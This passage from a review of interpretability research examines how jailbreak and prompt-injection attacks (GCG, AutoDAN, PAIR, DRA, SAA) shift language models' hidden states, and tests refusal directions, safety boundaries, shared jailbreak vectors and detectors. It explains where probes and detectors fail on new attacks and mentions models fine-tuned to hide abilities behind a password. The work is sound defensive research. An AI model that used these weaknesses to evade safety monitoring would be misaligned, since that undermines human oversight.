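They then placed 100 requests from AdvBench in the same plane, together with the jailbreak prompts that three automatic attacks made from them. GCG searches for a suffix, AutoDAN repeatedly varies a fluent prompt and selects among the results, and PAIR rewords the request. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave a helpful answer to the original request. The table gives average positions along the acceptance direction, on a scale where the harmful anchors are at 0% and the harmless ones at 100%.

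| Model | Plain requests | GCG (failed / successful) | AutoDAN (failed / successful) | PAIR (failed / successful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 20% / 50% | 17% / 49% | 59% / 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 17% / 53% | 35% / 51% | 55% / 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 45% / 48% | 41% / 53% | 61% / 64% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 49% / 52% | 23% / 45% | 57% / 55% |

In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the successful jailbreaks were closer to the harmless anchors than the failed ones. The gap was wide for GCG and AutoDAN in the Llama 2 models but only three or four percentage points in four of the other comparisons. Successful jailbreaks were still well short of the harmless anchors, and no single threshold separates success from failure. In Llama 2 7B, for example, failed PAIR prompts averaged 59%, which is closer to the harmless anchors than the 50% average for successful GCG prompts.

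Lin and colleagues also changed the goal of the GCG search to favour suffixes that moved the hidden state in the acceptance direction. In Llama 2 13B, the success rate rose from 26% to 62%. Compared with the averages, this is better evidence that the movement contributes to success, although the new suffixes may differ from the old ones in other ways.

The acceptance direction may track refusal instead of harm, so a prompt that moves along it may still be represented as harmful. A prompt may also move along it because it no longer amounts to a harmful request. Lin and colleagues count off-topic answers as failures for this reason, and give the example of a suffix with instructions to forget the request and tell a joke.

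Gemma 7B was the exception. The difference between the two sets of anchors accounted for only 8% of the variance in its hidden states, compared with at least 43% in Llama 2 7B. The researchers concluded that Gemma does not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and attributed this to a lack of explicit safety training. But a property that accounts for little of the variance can still separate two sets, and Llorente-Saguer's probes detected harmful prompts even in base models.

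### Leaving a region

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue for the second picture using a much larger sample. They ran 32,507 prompts through Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama: 20,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, 8,556 harmful requests from several datasets and 3,951 jailbreak prompts from seven attack methods. All seven methods started from requests in AdvBench, and one of them, AdvPrompter, supplied nearly half the jailbreak prompts.

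Gao and colleagues plotted the hidden states at the last token using multidimensional scaling, which arranges points in a plane so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. They preferred it to PCA because they mistakenly thought that PCA, which ignores labels, assumes linear separability. In their plots, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in most layers, while jailbreak prompts were separate from the harmful ones from the early layers onwards. They inferred that a closed surface, which they call the safety boundary, surrounds the harmful prompts, and that the model detects harm inside this boundary but becomes less sensitive to it outside.

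To find the boundary, they shifted the hidden states of harmful prompts at random:

h ← h + r · û

Here û is a random direction of length 1 and r is the distance of the shift. Only one layer was shifted at a time. With no shift, the model refused more than 99% of the requests. As r grew, the refusal rate fell sharply within a narrow range of distances, such as r = 10 to 20 in the first layer, and gradually outside it.

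The refusal rate falls fastest at what the researchers call the most vulnerable distance, which they use to estimate where the boundary lies. For example, if the rate is 99% at a distance of 10, 60% at 20 and 50% at 30, the steepest fall is between 10 and 20. In Vicuna, this distance increased with depth, so they inferred that the region widens in later layers.

### Larger samples, different plots

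Gao and colleagues also repeated the plots from three 2024 studies, *JailbreakLens*, *EEG-Defender* and *Jailbreak Antidote*. They first used the original number of prompts, only 60 to 100 of each type, and then used more.

| Earlier study | Type of plot | Jailbreaks in the small sample | Jailbreaks in the larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JailbreakLens* | PCA, first layer | Mostly on the harmless side of a straight line | Half among the harmful prompts |
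| *EEG-Defender* | PCA, layer 27 | Close to the harmless prompts | Apart from both other types |
| *Jailbreak Antidote* | t-SNE, layer 14 | Between the harmful and harmless prompts | On the harmful side |

The larger samples had 500 prompts of each type, except in the first plot, which had 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts.

These results show that the conclusions from the small plots were fragile. They don't establish the second picture, because the larger samples produced three different results, and only the plot of layer 27 separates the jailbreak prompts from both other types. The plots also differ in more than sample size. PCA chooses new axes for each dataset, so thousands of additional prompts on new topics can rotate the plane onto which it projects the points. In the third comparison, t-SNE can create or hide clusters by itself.

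### Testing the safety boundary

Gao and colleagues inferred from two-dimensional plots that harmful and harmless prompts are not linearly separable, but prompts that overlap in a plot may still be separable in Vicuna's 4,096 dimensions. They could have tested this directly by training a linear classifier in the full space. The result would have been informative because they had 28,556 prompts, about seven per dimension, which by Cover's result is too many for a hyperplane to separate them by chance.

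Vicuna is also a difficult model for finding a safety boundary. Gao and colleagues note that its developers gave it no additional safety training, and that models with weak safety training have unclear boundaries. The overlap in their plots may therefore be specific to such models.

A more serious problem is that the random shifts may simply damage the model. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of a list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry". Garbled text contains none of these phrases, so it would count as a failure to refuse. In the one example they describe in detail, the model refused a harmful request at a distance of 5, complied at 30, refused at 80 and complied again at 100. The answer at 80 began with a comma, and the one at 100 was written as a slide presentation. These oddities suggest a damaged model at least as strongly as they suggest one that failed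 to detect harm. A useful control would be to shift harmless questions by the same distances and check whether the answers remain correct.

A random shift also imitates a jailbreak poorly. It is nearly perpendicular to the acceptance direction, so a shift of length 20 typically moves the hidden state only 20/√4,096, or about 0.3, along that direction. Successful jailbreaks cover about half the distance between the anchors. The random shift does reliably move a prompt away from the centre of the harmful prompts, taking a point 20 from the centre to about √(20² + 20²), or 28, from it. Refusals would therefore become rarer with distance whether the model had a closed boundary or merely worked badly on unfamiliar hidden states.

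The most vulnerable distance also increases with depth, which fits both explanations. Hidden states generally move farther apart from layer to layer, so a shift of 20 is a smaller disturbance late in the model than early on. A late shift also has fewer layers left in which its effects can grow.

A measurement in the full space gives better evidence for the second picture. For each layer, Gao and colleagues computed the ball around the centre of the harmful prompts that contains 80% of them. Less than 40% of the jailbreak prompts fell inside. The jailbreaks therefore tended to lie farther from the centre, but perhaps not by much, since most points in a high-dimensional cloud are at similar distances from its centre. Harmless prompts with the same suffixes or templates might also lie outside the ball, but the researchers did not test any.

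They then built a defence that pulls hidden states inwards. In selected layers, it replaces a coordinate x with

x′ = α tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the average coordinate in that layer and α and β are adjustable settings. The result is never more than α from μ. With the defence in place, every jailbreak prompt lay inside the ball. This confirms only that the formula works as intended, because it would pull in an outlying harmless prompt just as well.

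In a test of 50 requests, the defence raised Vicuna's refusal rate from 4% to 100% for GCG prompts, from 30% to 76% for PAIR and from 6% to 44% for AutoDAN. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed, so the defence did not work by breaking the model. Unusually large coordinates therefore seem to help some jailbreaks succeed. But 56% of the AutoDAN prompts still avoided a refusal, even though the defence had brought such prompts inside the ball, so being inside this ball is not enough to make the model refuse. The true boundary could have another shape, but no one has measured it.

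A jailbreak that crosses the line may also leave the region, so most of these results fit both pictures. The two differ on what should happen when a harmful prompt moves directly away from the harmless ones. If there is only a line, the model should keep refusing, but if there is a closed boundary, it should refuse less often beyond some distance. Wollschläger and colleagues' results favour the line, because adding more of one of their refusal directions made the model more likely to refuse. They saw no sign of an outer limit, at least in those directions and at the strengths they tried.

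### Harmful and harmless requests in the same disguise

In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared jailbreak prompts with harmless requests in the same disguise, using Llama 3 8B. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues made this comparison. Zhang and Liu's team had a model rewrite harmful requests from AdvBench as harmless ones, keeping as much of the wording and sentence structure as possible, and checked the results with a safety classifier. They then disguised both versions in two ways, with CodeAttack and with DRA, which hides a request and has the model reconstruct it.

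For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on 10% of the prompts and tested it on the other 90%. The probe was almost perfect on plain requests, but its accuracy fell to about 80% on disguised ones, where it made roughly ten times as many errors. The disguised harmful and harmless requests were almost completely mixed on a PCA plot.

The two disguises therefore weaken the separation but do not remove it, even though the plot looks mixed. The true separation may be better than 80%, because AdvBench has only 520 requests and the probe would have had at most about 100 training examples. But rewriting a request changes some of its words, and the probe may have relied on traces of those words instead of a representation of harm.

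The same model gave harmful answers to about 94% of the DRA prompts and 90% of the CodeAttack prompts. A linear probe could thus recover information about harm from the hidden states of most disguised requests, but the model still rarely refused them.

### The dispute over layers

Researchers also disagree about where in the model jailbreaks take effect. As Gao and colleagues describe the dispute, *JailbreakLens* points to the early layers, where jailbreak prompts already resemble harmless ones. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) points to the early and middle layers, based on the words a model would produce from its intermediate hidden states. *Rethinking Jailbreaking through the Lens of Representation Engineering* (2024) points to the late layers, where a pattern associated with safety has its largest values. *EEG-Defender* describes a gradual drift from harmful to harmless as a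 prompt passes through the layers, while *Jailbreak Antidote* describes an abrupt change.

In Gao and colleagues' plots, the jailbreak prompts moved most in the early and middle layers. An automatic search for the best layers in which to apply their defence also mainly selected these, such as layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna 7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama 2 7B. But the search began with the defence switched on in layers 2 and 12, and its goal rewarded using few layers, which may explain why it settled near its starting point.

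Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, provide evidence that the best layers for detecting jailbreaks depend on the model. They built a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections for three small models that process text and images, and used separate validation data to choose the layers. A prompt injection is an instruction meant to override the application's instructions, which an attacker may hide in material the model reads, such as a web page. For text, the best range was the first half of the layers in Gemma 3 and Phi-3.5 but the second half in SmolVLM2. Zhang and colleagues found that disguised harmful and harmless requests were harder to distinguish in the earlier layers of Llama 3 8B.

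Some of the disagreement may come from treating separate questions as one. An early layer can detect that a prompt contains strange tokens, a middle layer can combine them into a request, and a late layer can turn the result into a refusal. Two types of prompt may therefore first differ at one layer and differ most at another, and the layer where a change alters the answer may be different again. Large values in late layers are weak evidence because hidden states tend to grow with depth.

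### Measuring the shape of a cloud

A more general way to compare types of prompt is to measure the shape of each cloud of points in the full space. Persistent homology does this using only the distances between points. It joins any two points that are closer than a chosen distance ε, fills in a triangle whenever three points are all joined to each other, and records what appears and disappears as ε grows.

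Take four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1:

1. While ε is below 1, no points are joined, and there are four separate components.
2. At ε = 1, the four sides appear. The points now form one component, and the sides enclose a hole, which counts as a loop.
3. At ε = 1.41, the diagonals appear. Every three corners are now joined, the triangles fill the square and the loop disappears.

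The loop has its birth at 1 and its death at 1.41, a lifetime of 0.41. A square twice as large also has one loop, but with its birth at 2 and its death at 2.83. The number of loops therefore describes the arrangement of the points, while births and deaths also depend on scale. A component ends when it merges with another, so the deaths of components show how spread out the points are.

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo et al., 2026) applied this method to prompt injections in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Each input consisted of a user's request and a block of retrieved text, which was harmless in the clean inputs and contained an extra task from a safety or security benchmark in the poisoned ones. Some of those benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the data overlap with jailbreaks, but the attacker's method is different.

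At each of several layers, the researchers drew 64 random samples of clean inputs and 64 of poisoned inputs, with 4,096 inputs in each sample. They computed each sample's components and loops from the hidden states at the last token and summarised them in 41 numbers, such as the average death of a component and the number of loops.

The poisoned clouds were more spread out and usually had fewer loops, which formed at larger distances and lasted longer. In Mistral 7B, a clean cloud had on average 4 more loops than a poisoned one in the first layer, 119 more in layer 8 and 166 more in layer 32. Fay and colleagues call this topological compression, because the shape becomes simpler even as the cloud expands. Scale alone doesn't explain the difference in loops, because multiplying all distances by the same factor would leave their number unchanged.

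The pattern had exceptions. In Phi-3 mini, the poisoned clouds had more loops than the clean ones in layer 32. In Mixtral, the pattern in loop lifetimes reversed in that layer. In Llama 3 70B, the number of loops showed no consistent trend.

The researchers also fine-tuned two models to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and compared prompts with and without it. The pattern was broadly similar in Llama 3 8B, but in the later layers of Mistral 7B the loops formed at larger distances when the password was present, the opposite of what one would expect from the prompt injection results. The pattern is therefore less likely to be a general sign of manipulation.

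### What perfect accuracy means for a cloud

A simple classifier using the summary numbers distinguished clean from poisoned clouds with 100% accuracy in all six models, but each decision covered 4,096 prompts together. An average difference too small to be useful for judging one prompt can be obvious across thousands. A chat service has to judge each prompt as it arrives, so this result does not provide a usable detector.

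The clouds were also not independent, because many prompts must have appeared in both training and test clouds. Each class's 64 samples of 4,096 prompts required about 262,000 draws, but the whole dataset has only slightly more than 62,000 inputs. In the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B, however, clouds of 100 prompts were enough for perfect accuracy, so this repetition is unlikely to explain the whole result.

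For single prompts, Fay and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned inputs, holding out 30% for testing. In Mistral 7B, accuracy was between 87% and 99.5% in the first layer and at least 99.5% in the later ones. Linear separation can work very well for prompt injections, whatever the shape of the clouds. But any additional task in the retrieved text changes the input, even if the task is harmless, so isolating the effect of an attack would require a comparison with harmless additional tasks.

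The researchers also tested attacks from a public competition, including some designed to evade a detector based on hidden states. In Mistral 7B, a cloud of clean prompts had 12 loops and a cloud of attacks had 4. However, the attack cloud had fewer points from which loops could form. It began with 50 components and the clean cloud with 64, and each point starts as its own component.

A second measurement links shape to the model's behaviour. Around each input, Fay and colleagues took the 30 nearest neighbours, found the variance along each principal component and computed

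dispersion = (sum of all variances except the largest) / (largest variance)

Dispersion is 0.5 for variances of 6, 2 and 1, and 2 for three variances of 3, so a low value means that the neighbours vary mainly along one direction. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, dispersion was lower for injections that the model refused than for clean inputs, and higher for injections that it carried out or ignored. This is consistent with refused prompts occupying a narrower part of the space, but it does not show a closed boundary around them. The researchers measured changes from a baseline hidden state, not the hidden states themselves.

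### Several groups instead of one region

Two sets of plots from 2026 show no sign that jailbreak prompts outside the region of plain harmful requests gather in a region of their own. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) projected Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for seven families of jailbreaks and for harmless prompts from four datasets onto three principal components. The jailbreak families differed in position and spread, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including those from XSTest.

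Dang and colleagues caution that such plots alone cannot show whether the families share a direction in the original space. Two families can lie far apart in a plot because of length or style and still differ from harmless prompts in the same way. The overlap in the plots is also inconclusive. The researchers used the plots only to motivate a defence that does not rely on a fixed direction or region. While the model writes its answer, the defence compares how widely the model spreads its attention with how widely it did so while reading the prompt, and weakens or reverses one layer's updates accordingly.

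Azov and colleagues plotted text and image inputs together on two principal components. In all three models, text and images occupied different areas. Image attacks formed fairly coherent local groups, while text attacks overlapped much more with harmless text. The researchers warn against reading the plots as evidence of linear separability across the whole space.

The overlap in the text prompts calls for caution for two more reasons. A projection that represents the large difference between text and images can show little of the differences among texts. The researchers also plotted layers from the range that worked best for images. In Gemma 3, that was the second half of the model, while the first half worked best for text.

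Their detector shows that the text attacks are less mixed with harmless text than the plots suggest. At each of a range of layers, it finds the labelled examples nearest to a new prompt by cosine similarity and computes the fraction that are malicious, then averages these fractions. The method requires only that some known attacks lie near the new one, so attacks need not form a single cluster or lie on one side of a boundary. In Phi-3.5, it caught 61% of the text jailbreaks in the test set and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts. In Gemma 3, the figures were 80% and 6%. All of these jailbreaks came from one benchmark, so the rates may differ for other attacks.

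A detector that relies on neighbours can fail when a new kind of attack has no known examples nearby. With Gemma 3, one such detector caught 99% of the image injections from one benchmark but missed all 140 from another, whose visual format did not occur in the training data. With Phi-3.5, the same method and training data caught every injection from both benchmarks, so whether a new attack falls near known ones depends on the model as well as the attack.

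## Whether different jailbreaks share one direction

Different types of jailbreak may share a direction even if they occupy separate areas in a plot of hidden states. If a role-play template and a gibberish suffix both shift a prompt's hidden state in the same direction, away from refusal, that shift could explain why both attacks work. A defence that blocked the shift might also stop new kinds of attack.

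The change that a jailbreak of type j makes to a harmful request can be written as

h_jailbreak − h_plain = a·s + t_j

where s is a direction common to all types, a is the distance the prompt moves along it, and t_j is the part specific to the type, such as the effect of a template's length and style. Any set of changes fits this equation if a is allowed to be zero. The claim of a shared mechanism is that a is well above zero for every type of successful jailbreak, and that movement along s is what makes the model answer. It predicts that a direction or probe learned from some attacks should work on the rest.

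### Vectors that counter other attacks

The main evidence for a shared direction comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, a study they first posted in 2024. They collected 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak, and tested seven chat models. For each type that worked on a model, they ran 282 of the requests with and without the jailbreak and averaged the differences:

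v_j = (1/282) × [the sum of h_jailbreak − h_plain over the 282 requests]

They took the hidden states from a middle layer at the end of the instruction. Both versions contain the same request, so subtracting one version's hidden states from the other's mostly removes the request's topic and leaves what the jailbreak added.

In the four models most susceptible to jailbreaks, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for different jailbreak types was 0.49 to 0.66. Much of this similarity could arise because every vector starts from the same plain requests. A shared starting point alone can produce cosines of about 0.5, as with Joad and colleagues' refusal directions. Two control vectors, one for translating the request into Italian and one for happiness, were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors, so at least not every change to a prompt points the same way.

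An intervention provides stronger evidence. Ball and colleagues took up to 20 successful prompts of each type and subtracted each jailbreak vector in turn from the hidden states at every token position. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that still succeeded, averaged over the vectors. For the middle column, the researchers first removed each vector's component along a harmfulness direction.

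| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Without the harmfulness component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

Vectors from one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all the others. Even with the vector from GCG suffixes, which are unintelligible and differ from request to request, no jailbreak prompts succeeded in the three models where the researchers tested it. The evidence is weaker for the Llama models, because only two or three types of jailbreak worked on them and the tests used 37 to 50 prompts per model, compared with at least 240 for the others.

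The vectors have a common effect, but the attacks may still work in different ways. Many different directions can induce refusal through a single threshold. Similarly, subtracting any vector that points partly away from refusal can restore refusal, whichever attack the prompt contains. The random vector controls for noise, but not for a general push towards refusal. Subtracting the vectors on harmless requests disguised in the same ways would show whether the models began to refuse everything.

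Subtracting the vectors also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 16 percentage points for Qwen1.5 14B, up to 5 for the Llama models and up to 2.8 for the other models. The near-perfect result for Qwen may therefore come partly from damage to the model, although the jailbreak vectors mostly produced direct refusals rather than garbled answers.

The different types of jailbreak may all move prompts away from plain harmful requests, but to different places. If so, subtracting any of the vectors moves a prompt part of the way back toward those requests. In the 2024 version of the study, a PCA plot of the changes in hidden states showed a separate cluster for each type.

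### Lower harmfulness as the common step

Ball and colleagues suggest that the shared component may reduce how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. They computed a harmfulness vector by comparing harmful questions with harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording. In most models, successful jailbreaks lowered the cosine similarity between this vector and the hidden state at the end of the instruction. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

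However, the size of the drop did not predict how often a jailbreak worked. The "poems" jailbreak caused one of the largest drops but succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen1.5 14B, the "evil confidant" persona caused a smaller drop but succeeded on about 96% of requests.

The middle column of the table tests harmfulness more directly. Without their harmfulness component, the vectors became much less effective in every model except MPT 7B, though they still worked better than a random vector. Lower harmfulness therefore seems to account for much of the common effect, but not all of it, and in MPT 7B for almost none. (The middle-column figures for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B are identical, down to the standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.)

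Removing this component hardly changed the cosine similarities between the jailbreak vectors. Most of their similarity therefore comes from something other than what makes them effective, which is another reason to trust the intervention more than the cosine similarities.

The harmfulness vector may also partly measure refusal. The 2024 version specifies that the hidden states come from the chat template's tag marking the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues later found that prompts group by refusal, not harmfulness, in this part of the template. Ball and colleagues knew this position was linked to refusal, so they repeated the measurement with a vector averaged over all the instruction tokens. Harmfulness still dropped, but by less in every model except MPT 7B. Some template jailbreaks leave the harmfulness score high at the last instruction token, so lower harmfulness is unlikely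 to be a step that all attacks share.

### Probes that fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and reported 10,800 jailbreak attempts, a count that presumably includes the 300 unmodified requests. They ran the prompts through five chat models and used an automatic grader to judge whether each answer fulfilled the request. They trained probes to predict success from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers.

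The study compared linear probes, which use a single direction, with two kinds of non-linear probe. The first, an MLP probe, computes several weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state (eight in this study), sets the negative sums to zero and combines the rest. This allows the boundary between predicted success and failure to bend. The probe could learn, for instance, that a prompt succeeds if it is very long or written in code, but not both. The second was a small transformer.

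When the training data included all the attack methods, the probes predicted success on new prompts with more than 80% accuracy in three models and at least 70% in Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Half the prompts in this test had succeeded, so guessing would give 50%. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of the training data in turn. These are the average accuracies:

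| Model | Linear probe | MLP probe | Transformer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 55% | 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 51% | 48% |

Accuracy was below 70% in every model except Ministral 8B, a Mistral model without explicit safety fine-tuning, and for many individual attacks it was below 50%. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. They added that a universal feature could still exist in a form their probes could not detect.

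50% accuracy is a misleading baseline for this second test, because the held-out sets probably didn't contain equal numbers of successes and failures. Each had 300 prompts, the same as the number of requests, so it probably contained every attempt with that method. In Gemma 7B, even the most successful method worked on only 35% of requests, so always predicting failure would probably have been right at least 65% of the time for every method. None of the three probes averaged that high, so they did worse on Gemma than the comparison with 50% suggests. Their low accuracy could still be due to a wrong threshold rather than a wrong direction, since a probe can rank all the prompts correctly and still put most of them on the wrong side of its boundary. The AUC would distinguish the two, because it depends only on the ranking.

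On new attacks, the MLP probes, which can learn curved boundaries, were less accurate than the linear probes in three of the five models. The linear probes' errors on these attacks therefore don't seem to come from being limited to a flat boundary. The MLP probes did transfer better between layers. In Ministral 8B, 33% of their transfers from one layer to another exceeded 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for the linear probes.

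The researchers used the probes to guide small changes to the models' hidden states. Changes guided by the MLP probes had a larger effect on how often the models complied with harmful requests than changes guided by the linear probes. This is causal evidence that the features the MLP probes detect affect compliance. It is weaker evidence that these features are non-linear, because the MLP method adjusts each hidden state individually, while the linear method adds the same vector to all of them.

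### How both results can be true

Ball and colleagues compare prompts with and without a jailbreak and test whether reversing the change the jailbreak causes restores refusal. Kirch and colleagues instead compare successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones. A direction common to all jailbreaks might also be present in failed attempts, so it would be little use for predicting success.

Even a direction that fully determines whether a jailbreak succeeds can be hard for a probe to isolate. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, x and y. The model answers a harmful request if x is above 3, and y reflects only the form of the prompt. Plain harmful requests lie at (0, 0). The training data contain role-play prompts at (4, 2), which succeed, and encoded prompts at (2, 0), which fail.

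1. The difference in means between successes and failures is (2, 2), so a probe based on it gives x and y equal weight. The midpoint between the two groups is (3, 1), and the probe therefore predicts success whenever x + y is above 4.
2. A new type of attack has y = 4. Its failed prompts lie at (2, 4) and its successful ones at (4, 4). The sums are 6 and 8, so the probe predicts success for all of them. If the attack usually fails, the probe is usually wrong.
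3. The vector for role-play prompts is (4, 2). Subtracting it from a successful prompt of the new type moves that prompt from (4, 4) to (0, 2). Now x is below 3, and the model refuses.

The role-play vector counters the new attack because it contains the shared component. The probe fails on the same attack because it also uses a component specific to the attack type it was trained on. Poor probe transfer is therefore not evidence against a partly shared mechanism, but it does make it less likely that a probe trained on current attacks will recognise future ones.

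Only Llama 3.2 3B appears in both studies. In that model, the jailbreak vectors were less effective against other attacks than in any other model Ball and colleagues tested, and the linear probe was about 64% accurate on held-out attacks. A direct comparison would use each jailbreak vector as a probe and measure its AUC for separating successful from failed attacks within each of the other jailbreak types.

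### Larger tests of transfer in 2026

Newer studies have tested detectors on many kinds of attack, but they measure whether a detector can spot an attack, not whether it can predict that the attack will succeed. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, trained linear probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts and tested them on 12 families of jailbreaks. The average AUC was between 0.88 and 0.95 across four models, so a direction learned without any of these jailbreaks usually scored them higher than ordinary prompts.

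Results vary widely between families, which the averages don't show. For SAA, an attack that combines a template with an optimised suffix, the linear probe's AUC was 0.97 in Mistral 7B but only 0.59 in Llama 3 8B, where the direction itself was nearly useless. Another detector, which compares a prompt with its nearest labelled neighbours, had an AUC of 0.92 for the same attack in Llama 3 8B. But with the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught only 0.2% of the SAA prompts. Transfer can therefore fail because the detector ranks prompts badly or because its threshold is wrong.

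Tehabsim and colleagues also replaced some of the neighbour-based detector's reference examples with SAA prompts. In Llama 3 8B, the detector then caught every SAA prompt in the test, but its average detection rate for the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. In Mistral 7B, the same change reduced the rate for the other families from 47% to about 10% and did not improve detection of SAA prompts. This detector doesn't use a single direction, so these results are not direct evidence against a shared direction, but they show how much detection can depend on which attacks the developer includes in the reference examples.

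Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) obtained much better transfer in *MechAudit-40*. They studied 40 attack methods in eight categories, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, poisoned databases and backdoors planted in training. When they left one method out of the training data, their detector caught 81% of that method's attacks on average and falsely flagged 0.7% of harmless inputs. When they left out a whole category, it still caught 78%.

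This detector flags an input if either of its two parts does. One part is a classifier made of many decision trees and trained on known attacks. The other measures how far an input's hidden state lies from those of harmless inputs. An attack can lie far away in any direction, so the detector can catch new methods even if they share no direction with the known ones.

Their data also contain evidence that types of jailbreak differ. The researchers measured how far each attack moved the hidden states at each layer of the model. Using only these measurements, they correctly identified the category of 33 of the 40 methods, leaving out the method being tested when they calculated each category's average measurements. Guessing would get about five right. The size of the movement did not reliably indicate whether an attack succeeded.

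A jailbreak direction transfers more easily when only the subject of the request changes. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. The researchers computed a jailbreak direction from requests in one category, such as privacy or violence, and used it to defend against jailbreaks in four others. The average success rates stayed within 1.8 percentage points of those with the original direction. This is useful for a defence, but it doesn't show that the direction would work against a different method of attack.

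### Two small tests

*When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of dangerous instruction for household robots. Its "textual jailbreaks" are openly dangerous, such as an instruction to ignite a curtain, while its "physical jailbreaks" sound harmless but have dangerous results, such as an instruction to microwave an egg. Neither is a jailbreak in the usual sense, because neither disguises a request to get past a refusal, but the comparison still tests whether one direction can cover different kinds of risk.

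The dataset had 300 safe tasks, 113 textual jailbreaks and 187 physical ones. For each kind of jailbreak, the researchers computed a difference in means from the safe tasks, using one layer of Qwen2.5 3B, and then classified all 600 tasks by their projections:

| Information used | Errors out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Textual direction only | 163 |
| Physical direction only | 159 |
| Both directions | 148 |
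| Full hidden state | about 83 |
| Word frequencies, without a language model | about 121 |

Adding the second direction removed only 11 to 15 errors, roughly as much as each count would vary by chance in a sample of this size. The full hidden state did far better than the two directions together, so most of the useful information lay outside them. Simple word frequencies also did better than the two directions.

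The angle between linear probes for textual and physical jailbreaks looks like stronger evidence that the two kinds of risk differ. The probes' directions were about 76 degrees apart. When the researchers split the same dangerous tasks into two groups at random, the angle averaged 60 degrees, and none of 200 random splits reached 76, so the larger angle is hard to attribute to chance. However, the researchers used a list of 25 keywords to decide which tasks counted as textual, so the angle may partly reflect those words instead of two representations of danger.

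The probe trained on textual jailbreaks caught 20% of the physical ones, while the probe trained on physical jailbreaks caught 68% of the textual ones. A partly shared direction could produce this asymmetry if openly dangerous instructions lie farther along it, because a threshold set for those instructions would miss milder cases. Two unrelated directions would not obviously produce it.

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 13B the same 50 jailbreak prompts while varying the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's text. One condition had no personality and five had different personalities. The success rate ranged from 6% to 38% across the six conditions. A linear probe trained on the resulting 300 examples predicted success with an AUC of about 0.97, and the average projection for each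 condition correlated with its success rate at 0.94.

Both numbers probably overstate how well the probe works. Only 56 of the 300 attempts succeeded, and every condition used the same 50 requests. Unless the researchers kept all versions of a request together when they split the data for training and testing, the probe could have learned to recognise requests that tend to succeed. The correlation is calculated from six points, and it is partly automatic, because a probe that gives successful attempts higher scores will also give a higher average to conditions with more successes.

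A more informative test used 15 role prompts from a public collection, such as one in which the model acts as a maths teacher. Without retraining, the probe had an AUC of 0.89 on these prompts, and the correlation fell to 0.61, so the axis generalises to new system prompts to some extent. Park and colleagues make no causal claim about the axis, and they fitted it to a single attack on a single model. They had also run two other attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, on the same model, so applying the axis unchanged to those prompts would test whether different jailbreaks share it.

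## Whether unusual text and jailbreaks share a region

A detector that flags every prompt far from harmless ones, as one part of Guo and colleagues' detector does, can catch new attacks without using a direction that attacks share. But some harmless prompts also lie far from the rest. Program code, a garbled transcript or a question in a rare language may lie as far away as an attack. If such text falls in the same region as jailbreaks, the detector will flag both.

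### Four kinds of unusual text

Text can be unusual in at least four ways. It may contain a rare token, such as one of the under-trained tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. It may put common tokens in an improbable order, as in "egg gently the boil". Its ordinary words may be split into non-standard tokens, such as "boil" into four separate letters. Or it may describe an unusual situation in fluent prose, such as a lighthouse keeper who wants tax advice for a ghost.

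The standard measure of unusual text is perplexity, which depends on the probability p that a model gives each token after reading the ones before it. For a prompt of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

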